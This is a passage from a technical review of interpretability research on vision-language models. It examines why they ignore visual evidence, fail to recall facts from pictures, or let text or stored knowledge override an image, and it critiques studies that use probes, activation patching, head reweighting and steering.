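Nobody can measure q directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers instead added noise to the object and used the rate at which the probes then found nothing. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The LLaVA figure corresponds to a q of about 69%.

The substitution assumes that the probes are at least as likely to find nothing in a clean picture without evidence as in a noisy one, which may not be true. Image tokens for a banana may resemble "yellow" simply because bananas are usually yellow, and the probes would count that as evidence even if the model had lost the actual colour. Noise makes the banana harder to recognise, so it would also remove this false evidence and lead to an overestimate of q. If the true q were 30%, the bound for LLaVA would drop to 48%.

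Some of the errors may also come from questionable labels. The researchers merged the dataset's detailed annotations into broader ones, which changed "off white" to grey and "octagonal" to triangular. A model that calls an off-white wall white would then be marked wrong, while a probe trained on the merged labels could answer grey and be marked right.

To test whether the model could make better use of the evidence, they added 2 to the attention scores between the question and the image tokens in the object's box at every layer. This multiplies those tokens' weights by about 7.4 relative to all others. It corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without, but made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object is probably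 not the only cause.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked for unused evidence by asking the model what it could see. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." From the text alone, it may say "volleyball". The researchers divided the task into four stages:

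| Stage | Question in the beach example |
|---|---|
| Identify the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? |
| Identify the relationship | Are the women playing soccer? |
| Reject the misleading cue | Are the women playing volleyball? |
| Decide | Fill in the blank |

Averaged over four open models, accuracy was lower when the model kept its wrong text-only answer after receiving the picture than when it corrected the answer. The gap was 9.8 points at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third. The third gap is less informative than its size suggests, because the third question partly measures the same error again. A model that has just filled in "volleyball" will probably also agree that the women are playing volleyball. Models also failed the third stage in about 40% to 47% of the cases they went on to correct, so passing it isn't necessary for a right answer.

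The closest match to unused evidence is a wrong completion after correct answers at all three earlier stages. Fang and colleagues split these cases by how strongly the text alone favoured the wrong word:

prior = P(wrong word) / (P(wrong word) + P(correct word))

All five models tested were less accurate when this prior was at least 0.99, by 1.8 to 7.8 points. The largest difference could be chance, since it comes from 10 errors in 99 cases with a prior that strong and 1 in 43 with a weaker one. In 500 selected pairs of captions, rewording the text to weaken the prior, for example from "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her", could change the completion while the answers to the earlier questions stayed the same. Because these pairs were selected, they show that a strong prior can affect the last step but not how often it does.

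At that last step, models that had passed the first three stages completed the sentence wrongly only about 2% to 10% of the time. The results for LLaVA imply a much higher rate. It answered 39.2% of the attribute questions wrongly, and if evidence was present for 84.4% of those errors, it was wrong at least 35% of the time when evidence was present. The models, tasks and standards of evidence all differ. A probe reads the hidden states directly, whereas a yes-or-no question detects information only if it has already reached an answer. Information that can reach one answer seems usually to reach another, which would mean that most of the loss occurs between the image tokens and the text tokens rather than when the model chooses between words at the end.

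Neither study provides evidence that overlap erases visual detail. VELens detects a colour by how closely the image tokens resemble the word for it, so the model can answer wrongly even when the tokens most resemble the right word.

### Facts that a picture fails to call up

A model can also fail to use stored knowledge when it answers. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, asked models the same question in two ways. One version named the subject, such as Stonehenge, and included an uninformative image, such as random pixels. The other showed a picture of the subject and referred only to "the image". The subjects were landmarks, foods, everyday objects and handwritten digits.

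A model might fail the second version because it doesn't recognise Stonehenge or lacks the fact. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the model could identify the pictured subject and could answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could answer without knowing the subject.

Across seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families, average accuracy was 84.70% when the prompt named the subject and 42.05% when an image showed it. For digits, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 31.28%. A model could identify a handwritten 5 and work out 5 + 17, but often failed to add 17 to "the digit in the image". The filters exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they select questions the model already answered correctly with the name in the prompt, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop of half. These models are older, and newer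 ones may do better.

Ashok and colleagues compared the last token's hidden states in successful and failed cases in LLaVA-Vicuna-7B. They applied the logit lens to multiple-choice versions of the questions, so that each answer was a single letter. In successful cases, the chosen letter's probability began to rise earlier and ended higher. In failed cases, much of the rise came after layers 15 to 25, where earlier work suggests that language models retrieve facts. The hidden states in failed cases also grew less similar to those from a run with both the picture and the name. The researchers infer that the picture gave too weak a signal to trigger recall. But late hidden states largely reflect the answer, and the two runs would normally give the same answer only in successful cases, so some of the divergence results from the failure rather than causing it.

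A linear probe on the last token's hidden state at layer 20 predicted these failures with 92.55% to 99.34% accuracy on the four sets of subjects. On OKVQA, a broader set of questions about photographs, its accuracy was 64.32%, compared with 51.34% for always guessing the more common outcome. A control task would help here, because if the model always fails on certain subjects, a probe can score well by recognising those subjects without detecting anything about the failure itself. The weak result on OKVQA would be expected if the probe relied partly on recognising subjects.

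*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on ordinary exam questions in which pictures replaced some of the words. A question about drawing aces from a deck, for instance, might show the cards instead of naming them. Accuracy fell in every model, by 4.2 to 47.4 points, averaging 19.6. In a closer analysis of nine models, the drop was 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more.

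Two controls help locate the problem. One kept the original words and added blank white images to make the input as long as in the picture version. The other replaced each word with an image of the printed word. The table shows percent accuracy for three open models and one closed model.

| Model | Words | Words plus blank images | Printed words as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
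| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |

Blank images made almost no difference, so longer inputs don't explain the drop. In seven of the nine models, including Qwen3-VL-4B, most of the loss appeared only with pictures of things, so these models can use information from the vision encoder, at least when the image shows printed words. LLaVA-OV-7B lost nearly as much with printed words as with pictures.

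Unlike Ashok and colleagues, Hua and colleagues did not check whether each model recognised each picture, so their figures combine failed recognition with failed recall. Some pictures were also ambiguous. Two people choosing among four possible meanings for each picture were right about 90% of the time, and the average question contains more than four pictures. But ambiguity can't explain most of the gap in weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 5.8 points on the same pictures.

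Training can also narrow the gap. After Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on text in which pictures replaced some of the words, its gap was 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same material without pictures. Text accuracy did not fall. The model evidently had much of the relevant knowledge already and learned to retrieve it when shown pictures.

### Image tokens that become text-like too late

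If a model can reach the same knowledge more easily from words than from images, it may process the two with different parts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They gave each model five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. For counting, they used either a list of words such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the objects. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

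For each task and form, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that does most of the work. They replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived:

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. If D is 5 in the full model, 1 when the researchers replace every component, and 4.4 when they keep only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.85. They used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8.

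On average, the picture and text circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components, after a correction for chance. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that hold the image or its text equivalent, 12% at the question and 38% at the last token. Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the picture and text circuits. Swapping the parts that process the question or produce the answer had little effect, but swapping those that process the image or its text equivalent reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how they process the content itself, before the model uses it to process the question.

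They then compared each image token with the tokens of the matching text at the same layer and kept the highest cosine similarity. The average rose slowly through the layers, though where alignment appears depends heavily on the measure. By the time it was high, the question tokens had already received most of the image information they would get. An image token that becomes more text-like at layer 20 can't improve what the question tokens received from it at layer 15.

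Back-patching copies the image tokens' hidden states from a later layer into an earlier one. The researchers ran the model once and saved the later states. They then ran it again, replaced the image tokens' states at the earlier layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run as usual. For counting in Qwen2-VL, moving states from around layer 20 to around layer 15 worked best. Across the models and tasks, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text.

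Back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, and the extra processing could help by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text versions, which were text-like from the start. The gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This favours the timing explanation but doesn't establish it, since image tokens might need more processing than words for some other reason. One could test this by removing the text-like part of the later states before copying them back and checking whether the gain disappears.

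The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. The gain was smallest on factual recall, the task most relevant to the Stonehenge results. Accuracy there rose by 0.3 points in Qwen2-VL, 2.4 in Pixtral and 1.8 in Gemma, and in Qwen and Gemma the text control did better in more than half of the comparisons. Pixtral's accuracy on these questions was 83.4% with names and 45.0% with pictures, so nearly all of that gap remained after back-patching. Late alignment may explain part of the trouble with counting or judging a scene, but recall from pictures seems to fail for an additional reason.

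Timing may also explain some of the unused evidence in *Encoded but Unused*. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence about colour rose sharply only near the last layers. VELens combines all the layers, so it can count a colour as present even if the colour becomes readable too late for the question tokens to use it. But the logit lens works poorly on early layers, so the colour may have been present earlier in another form.

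Replacing early image tokens with more text-like ones made answers about pictures more accurate, which points against the claim that image tokens lie too close to text. But the tasks didn't use pictures that contradict the model's stored knowledge, so they can't show whether the same change would make a model more likely to say that a five-legged horse has four legs.

### Failed recall can look like visual override

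Strictly defined, visual override occurs only when the model retrieves an answer from stored knowledge but gives the one suggested by the picture instead. The howling wolf example fits fairly well, because the words alone are enough for the model to retrieve "moon".

The blue strawberry is harder to classify. If the question asks what colour "this object" usually is, the model may fail to recall from the picture that strawberries are red. It would then answer "blue", the only colour available to it. It would give the same answer if it had recalled that strawberries are red and the picture had overridden that knowledge. High accuracy on normally coloured strawberries doesn't rule out a failure of recall, because the model can read "red" from the picture.

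Ashok and colleagues' method suggests a better comparison. Researchers could show the model a grey drawing of a strawberry and ask what colour the object usually is, once with its name in the prompt and once without. If the model answers "red" only when the prompt includes the name, its errors on the unnamed blue strawberry are at least partly failures of recall. If it answers "red" both times but "blue" for the blue strawberry, the blue picture is overriding knowledge that the model can retrieve.

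The results in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* suggest that pictures don't always weaken recall. But where recall does fail, suppressing the image's influence would not produce the right answer, because the model would have no retrieved fact to use instead.

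## Interventions that change which source wins

To investigate why a model's answer follows one source over the other, researchers can change something inside the model and check whether the answer switches to the other source. Answers and probes alone can't establish the reason. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on what they change.

### Patching, removing, reweighting and steering

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. Lietzow and colleagues asked the model two questions about the same picture of a blue strawberry. In the source run, they asked what colour the strawberry is "here", and the model answered "blue". In the target run, they asked what colour a strawberry is "usually", and it answered "red". They saved the output of one component, such as an attention head, at the last token of the source run. Then they repeated the target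 run, replacing the component's own output with the saved one and letting the remaining layers run as normal.

If D is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", the effect of the patch is

R = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

Suppose D is 2 in the target run, −4 in the source run and −1 after the patch. Then R = (−1 − 2) / (−4 − 2) = 0.5, so this one component accounts for half the difference between the runs. D is now negative, so the answer has changed to "blue".

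Patching can only reveal components that carry whatever differs between the two runs. Here only the question differs, so components with high scores carry the effect of the question. Finding components that carry the effect of the picture would require two runs with different pictures and the same question.

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to test whether the model needs it. If two heads carry the same information, removing one may not change the answer, even though patching either one could.

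Head reweighting changes how much attention chosen heads give to image tokens or text tokens. Steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state, usually the average difference between hidden states from two kinds of run. Steering can show that moving the state in that direction is enough to change the answer, but not that the model normally reaches its answer that way.

### Reweighting heads in the wolf test

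The wolf howling at the sun comes from WHOOPS-AHA!, which Ortu and colleagues built from an existing collection of 500 implausible scenes. For each scene, GPT-4o wrote a sentence for the model to complete and two lists of possible next words, one that fits common knowledge ("moon", "night") and one that fits the picture ("sun", "daylight"). The researchers dropped scenes where the picture's word was already more likely without the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 432 for Gemma3-12B. With the picture added, the common-knowledge word was more likely than the picture's word in only 27% of scenes for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma3.

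They then applied the logit lens to what each part of the model adds to the last token's hidden state. In LLaVA-NeXT, attention blocks tended to favour the picture's word from about layer 15, most strongly in the last four of the 32 layers. Feed-forward blocks more often favoured the common-knowledge word, most strongly in the last layer.

Only a few heads strongly favoured one word over the other. The researchers selected the 20 that most favoured the picture's word ("picture heads") and the 20 that most favoured the common-knowledge word ("knowledge heads"). In LLaVA-NeXT, picture heads gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for knowledge heads and 22% for the average head. In Gemma3, the figures were 52% for picture heads and 25% for knowledge heads.

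Ortu and colleagues tested whether these heads affect the answer by changing the heads' attention weights at the last token. They multiplied the picture heads' weights on image tokens by 1 − λ and the knowledge heads' weights on text tokens by 1 + λ. A positive λ therefore favours stored knowledge over the picture, and a negative λ does the reverse.

With positive λ, the common-knowledge word won in up to 74% of scenes for LLaVA-NeXT and 83% for Gemma3. With negative λ, LLaVA-NeXT's figure fell to 16%. The paper gives Gemma3's starting point as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Making the same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had no substantial effect. The selected heads therefore influence which word wins, but λ changes both groups at once, so the result doesn't show whether weakening the picture's influence or strengthening that of stored knowledge mattered more.

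Although the last three feed-forward blocks favour stored knowledge, intervening on them made little difference. A part of the model can evidently add to a word's score even if changing that part has little effect on the answer.

The result doesn't depend on one set of pictures. When the researchers repeated the selection on photographs of recoloured objects, they got 13 of the same 20 picture heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3, and 10 of the same 20 knowledge heads in each model. Two random selections of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

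The picture heads also attend to the implausible object. In 20 images, Gemma3's picture heads gave it a median of 4.41 times as much attention as the background, compared with 0.92 times for random heads. Zeroing the image tokens that LLaVA-NeXT's picture heads attended to most made the common-knowledge word win much more often, eventually about 80% of the time. Zeroing the same number of random tokens had little effect. The override therefore depends on the image tokens for the implausible object, not on a general effect of including a picture.

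Ortu and colleagues also argue that the picture heads handle conflicts specifically, because suppressing their attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged. But POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and a head that raises the score of "sun" may not help produce "yes". A closer control would have the model name something in an ordinary picture.

### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

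A head's attention weights normally come from a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Ortu and colleagues varied λ between −3 and 3. At λ = 3, the formula multiplies the picture heads' image weights by −2 and the knowledge heads' text weights by 4. The weights would then add up to −0.83 for a picture head that gave 61% of its attention to the image, and to 3.13 for a knowledge head that gave 29% to the image.

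A negative weight reverses a head's contribution. Suppose a picture head's attention to the image adds 0.6 to the logit of "sun". At λ = 1, the contribution disappears. At λ = 3, it becomes −1.2, so the head lowers the logit of "sun" by twice as much as it originally raised it. "Moon" could then beat "sun" even if the model hasn't retrieved anything more about wolves.

In the researchers' own checks, the common-knowledge word's average rank in LLaVA-NeXT's whole vocabulary fell from 3 before the intervention to 31 at λ = 3. A few extreme cases could account for much of that change, but it suggests that "moon" often ranked above "sun" while other words ranked above both. The 74% figure therefore measures how often one word scored higher than the other, not how often the model would say it.

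Captions are a rougher check. At λ = 3 they were still fluent, but some details changed. One caption's description changed from a boy in a striped shirt and patterned tie to a child holding a piece of paper or a small object. At λ = 10 the captions became repeated fragments such as "spr spr spr".

The random heads only partly control for this problem. Most heads add little to either word's score, so multiplying their weights by −2 would barely change the comparison. Heads that attend to the image just as strongly but favour neither word would be a better control.

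Other interventions carry the same risk to different degrees. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers an input they have never received. Patching copies states that the model produced, but it can combine parts of two runs in a way that no single input would. If the answer then changes, the cause may be this unusual combination rather than the information the researcher meant to transfer.

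### When the picture stays the same and the question changes

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) also studied conflicts by changing the question, as Lietzow and colleagues did. Its dataset, Visual CounterFact, is the source of the blue strawberry. It contains 575 pictures of objects in the wrong colour and 877 that reverse the usual sizes of two objects, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. The three models tested were right at least 81% of the time when asked about the colour of "this" object. When asked about "most" objects of that kind, they were right 84% to 87% of the time with ordinary pictures but only 38% to 47% with recoloured ones.

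For the steering vector, they took the last token's hidden state after each question and averaged the difference over N pictures:

S = (1/N) Σ (h_this − h_most)

Adding S should move the answer towards the picture, and subtracting it should move the answer towards stored knowledge. S was added or subtracted at several consecutive layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the model. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer in cases where the model hadn't given that answer before.

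| Model | Colour, towards the picture | Colour, towards knowledge | Size, towards the picture | Size, towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
| Average | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

Adding S resembles changing "most" to "this" after the model has read the question. The high success rates show that the last token's state contains something like an instruction about which source to use, and the model acts on it. They don't show that the model would find the same direction without such a question. Golovanevsky and colleagues averaged the vector over the dataset they tested it on and reported the most effective layers, so the rates may be somewhat inflated.

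Steering towards the picture worked better in every comparison. Lietzow and colleagues offer a reason, based on five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. They used only pictures for which a model gave both expected answers, such as "blue" for the strawberry in the picture and "red" for strawberries in general. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads stood out in patching, most of them in the second half of the model. Some of these heads promoted the answer from the run they came from, and the rest worked against it.

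Removing all the promoting heads at once changed between 68% and 96% of the "usually" answers, but only between 0.8% and 7.5% of the "here" answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the model answers from the picture by default, and from stored knowledge only when these heads override the picture's answer.

The researchers divide the heads into a few late "writing" heads, which add the answer itself, and "routing" heads. When they subtracted a writing head's output for one question from its output for the other, the logit lens placed the picture's colour among the top 20 words in over 80% of cases. This almost never happened with the routing heads, although the model still needed them. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads gave 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention to the image for the "here" question. In PaliGemma their attention hardly changed, so the difference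 must lie in what they took from the tokens they attended to.

The promoting heads may carry stored knowledge, or they may just carry the word "usually". In the second case, removing them would make the model answer as if the question were about the strawberry in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast can't fully separate these possibilities. When they kept the question fixed and varied the picture, removing the promoting heads changed 1.8% to 40.6% of picture-based answers. The picture's answer was still more robust, but by less than the main experiment suggests.

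The "usually" answers may also be more fragile to begin with. These models often follow the recoloured picture even when the question is about what is usual, so when they don't, the answer may be only narrowly favoured. Removing the heads that worked against an answer is a rough test of this, because the model doesn't seem to need them. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing them changed 19.2% of "usually" answers and no "here" answers. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, it changed less than 1% of both, so fragility can't explain most of the effect.

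The patching results don't support the paper's claim that the promoting heads are sufficient, as well as necessary, for the stored-knowledge answer. Copying single heads from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed between 26.9% and 74.0% of answers. But showing that a head is sufficient for "red" requires copying it from the "usually" run into the "here" run, and that changed at most 2.6%. Copying the whole group of heads at once might change more answers.

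A test on WHOOPS! pictures suggests that the heads aren't specific to colour. Across the five models, the selection procedure found 66 of the 74 original promoting heads again. Removing the newly selected group changed between 38.1% and 59.3% of "usually" answers and between 3.7% and 14.3% of the others. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

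### When written text contradicts the picture

The same model can favour the picture over stored knowledge but written text over the picture. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset that pairs images with contradictory statements. LLaVA-v1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, followed the picture only 9.2% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL did so 80.7% of the time. In the wolf test, however, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the picture's word over the common-knowledge word in 73% of scenes. The two tests differ in other ways, but a general preference for images or for language can't explain both of LLaVA-NeXT's results.

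Feed-forward layers also seem to matter more here than in the wolf test. Replacing their output in the layers where each model settles on an answer changed 73.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's text-following answers and 23.4% of LLaVA's. But Qwen2.5-VL followed the text in at most 19.3% of all cases, so the replacement would have changed at most about 14% of all its answers and 21% of all LLaVA's.

The study concludes that these layers strengthen the text's answer only after conflicting text has activated it. That could explain why changing them did little in the wolf test, where the prompt contained no false statement. The two studies also intervened on different models and layers, so the type of conflict may not be the whole reason.

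Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, traced a similar conflict through the layers. They paired pictures with false written context, such as a red car with text that calls it blue, and used only questions that a model reliably answered correctly when the context was true. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the position where the answer appears and computed

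MDR = log(P(picture's answer) / P(text's answer))

This measure is positive when the picture's answer is ahead. When LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the text, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. The researchers call this pattern late-layer textual override. At the layer where the probabilities changed most abruptly, 85% of the failures shifted towards the text, and 89% of the successes under conflict shifted towards the picture or held steady.

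These percentages are less informative than they seem, because the final answer largely determines whether the ratio rises or falls. In a failure, the text's answer ends up ahead, so if the picture's answer led earlier, the ratio has to fall. The picture's early lead is more interesting, although the logit lens is least reliable in early layers and the ratio can favour the picture's answer even when both answers are very unlikely.

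The correction they propose acts on the model's output and leaves the hidden states alone. It takes the top answer at the layer of abrupt change and mixes that layer's logits into the final ones with weight

λ = P_change × (1 − P_final / P_change)

where both probabilities refer to that answer. (If the answer has become more likely by the end, λ is 0.) Suppose "red" has a probability of 0.8 at the layer of change and 0.1 at the end. Then λ = 0.8 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.7. If the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue" is 2 at the earlier layer and −2 at the end, the mixture gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8, and the model answers "red".

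With ordinary decoding, the method raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on the conflict questions from 42.35% to 49.51%, and Qwen3-VL's from 75.58% to 77.42%. Some errors evidently involve a correct answer that the model later replaces, but most of LLaVA's errors remained. The method also raised LLaVA-1.6's score on POPE, which includes no false context, from 85.4 to 88.2. It may therefore correct a more general problem in the late layers than over-reliance on written text.

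When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed LLaVA-NeXT recoloured objects and asked about "most" of them, the usual colour, which comes from stored knowledge, often led at first, and the picture's colour overtook it late. The lead changed at least once in 58% of cases in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. Visual information therefore does not always come first and then lose to language.

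Detecting a conflict may also be separate from resolving it. Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, found that a linear probe could detect a conflict in the middle layers of LLaVA-OV-7B, and that the attention patterns linked to detecting and resolving it diverged at different stages. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports that models usually detect when a picture and caption disagree. It identifies "router" heads that work for both kinds of input and "promotion" heads specific to one kind. Intervening on these heads made the models better at reporting the source the question asked for.

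### Why patching the last token can fail

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the work on attention at the last token. The researchers tested ten models on pictures such as a blue banana and patched nine of the models, using 100 pictures for each. To patch a model, they saved the hidden states at a single layer from a run with an ordinary yellow banana and copied them into the run with the blue one. This layer came shortly before the point where the logit lens on the last token typically begins to favour "blue".

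Copying the states of every token changed 60% to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual colour, while copying only the last token's state changed 0% to 1%. The researchers conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text-only models, fails in VLMs because visual information is spread across many image tokens. Yet Ortu and colleagues changed many outcomes by adjusting attention at the last token alone.

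Both results can hold because the last token keeps taking information from the image in later layers. Suppose the last token's score is the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "yellow". With the blue banana, attention to the image adds 0.5 up to layer 12 and 4 afterwards, while stored knowledge subtracts 1 in the later layers. With a yellow banana, the image would contribute −0.5 and −4.

| Change to the blue-banana run | Score | Answer |
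|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 4 − 1 = 3.5 | Blue |
| Patch the last token after layer 12 | −0.5 + 4 − 1 = 2.5 | Blue |
| Patch the image tokens after layer 12 | 0.5 − 4 − 1 = −4.5 | Yellow |
| Patch every token after layer 12 | −0.5 − 4 − 1 = −5.5 | Yellow |
| Patch the last token after the final layer | −0.5 − 4 − 1 = −5.5 | Yellow |
| Stop attention from the last token to the image after layer 12 | 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 | Yellow |

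Patching the last token after layer 12 fails because the image tokens still represent a blue banana, and the last token attends to them again in later layers. Head reweighting leaves the image tokens unchanged but works because it changes that later attention.

The timing in real models fits this explanation. In LLaVA-NeXT, the logit lens begins to favour the picture's colour at about layer 13 of 32 on average, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched the model near that layer. Ortu and colleagues found that the heads with strong preferences were concentrated in the final layers. When Lietzow and colleagues patched the last token, most of the effect appeared in a range of layers starting 52% to 76% of the way through the model. However, their two runs differed in the question, not the picture, so this is only indirect evidence about when colour reaches the last token.

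*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh et al., 2025) compared the last token's state with and without the picture, grouping questions by whether removing the picture changed the model's answer. In the early layers, removing the picture moved the state by about the same amount in both groups. The effect became clearly larger for questions whose answer changed only around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20 to 22 in Gemma-3-4B. Some difference near the end is inevitable because the grouping depends on the final answers, but its late start suggests that the last token doesn't have the decisive visual information until then.

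The claim that last-token patching fails in VLMs is therefore too broad. It must work after the final layer, because the logits depend only on that token's state. Patching the last token at every layer, with the same models and pictures, would show at which layer it starts to have an effect.

The whole-sequence result has the opposite problem of being almost guaranteed. Once every token has its state from the yellow-banana run, the later layers repeat that run's calculations, so the model will say "yellow" if that was its answer to the yellow banana. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that the chosen layer affects the decision, but patching the whole sequence at a much earlier or later layer should give the same result.

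They also point out that none of the 900 patched runs changed from "yellow" to "blue", and infer that the effect goes in only one direction. But there is no reason to expect copying in the states of a yellow banana to produce "blue". "Yellow" is both the usual colour of bananas and the colour in the copied picture, so a change from "blue" to "yellow" doesn't show that stored knowledge overrode visual evidence. The answer may instead come from the copied picture. Head reweighting doesn't have this ambiguity, because it introduces no second picture.

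In LLaVA-NeXT, patching only the image tokens changed 58 of 100 answers, nearly as many as the 60 changed by patching the whole sequence, while patching only the text tokens changed none. Most of the colour information that affected the answers was therefore still in the image tokens at that layer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens changed 57 answers and patching the whole sequence changed 82, so some of the information had probably already reached the text tokens. Patching only the text tokens still changed no answers, presumably because the image tokens could supply the original colour again.

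The two steering studies also succeed at different layers and tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to every token, which worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0% at layer 3, but by no more than 0.3 points near the layer where the picture's answer takes the lead. A version based on a sparse autoencoder reached 87.4%. Steering only the last token had no effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues succeeded with the last token at later layers, but their vector carries the difference between two questions, which the model uses at that token to select a source. A difference between two pictures has to be added to the image tokens before their information passes to the last token.

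Their success rates aren't directly comparable either. The 92.5% figure covers only cases where the model hadn't already given the intended answer, whereas InternVL2's 3.8-point gain is a change in overall accuracy. InternVL2 initially got 16.4% of answers wrong, so the gain is equivalent to fixing about 23% of its errors, net of any new ones.

### Where overlap fits in

None of these experiments measured how close image tokens lie to text tokens, or whether the two vary along the same directions. They compared other things:

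| Study | Main comparison inside the model |
|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues | Outputs of attention heads and vocabulary vectors |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Component outputs for two questions |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Last-token states for two questions |
| Li and colleagues on late-layer override | Probabilities of two answers at each layer |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Hidden states for two versions of a picture |
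| Long and colleagues | Last-token states with and without a picture |

The CLEVR-CONFLICT study also used patching and the logit lens to find where a model settles on an answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues include a PCA plot, but it shows last-token states before and after steering, not image and text embeddings. These studies attribute which source wins to attention heads and late layers, and do not test the geometric explanation.

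These interventions limit what overlap between image tokens and text vectors could explain. In LLaVA, a question placed after the picture can't affect the image tokens. The tokens for a blue strawberry are therefore identical at every layer whether the question is about "this" strawberry or "most" strawberries, and so is any measure of their overlap with a fixed set of text vectors. Yet the answer can change from "blue" to "red". Overlap might make one source harder to ignore, but something else must cause the answer to change.

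An attention head can make the model more likely to output "sun" even if the image tokens it draws on don't resemble the vector for "sun". The head's learned matrices transform those tokens first, and only the result added to the last token has to point towards that vector. Image tokens that already resemble "sun" might still make this easier.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also provide evidence against one version of the overlap explanation, that language override occurs because image tokens have lost visual detail. They measured the distance between a model's hidden states for the recoloured and ordinary pictures. This distance was about as large when the usual colour won as when the picture's colour won, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. A linear probe for the object's colour was also almost equally confident in both cases. Overlap could still reduce visual detail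 equally in every picture, but that wouldn't explain why a model gets the colour of one banana right and another wrong.

To combine the two approaches, researchers could first reduce overlap, for example by removing the main text directions from the image tokens, and check whether the answer in the wolf example changes from "sun" to "moon". They could then repeat the edit while using patching to hold the outputs of the picture heads and knowledge heads at their original values. If the answer no longer changed, overlap would be affecting it through those heads; if it still changed, overlap would be affecting it some other way. If the first edit had no more effect than removing equally large directions unrelated to text, the heads would be the better explanation for this kind of override.
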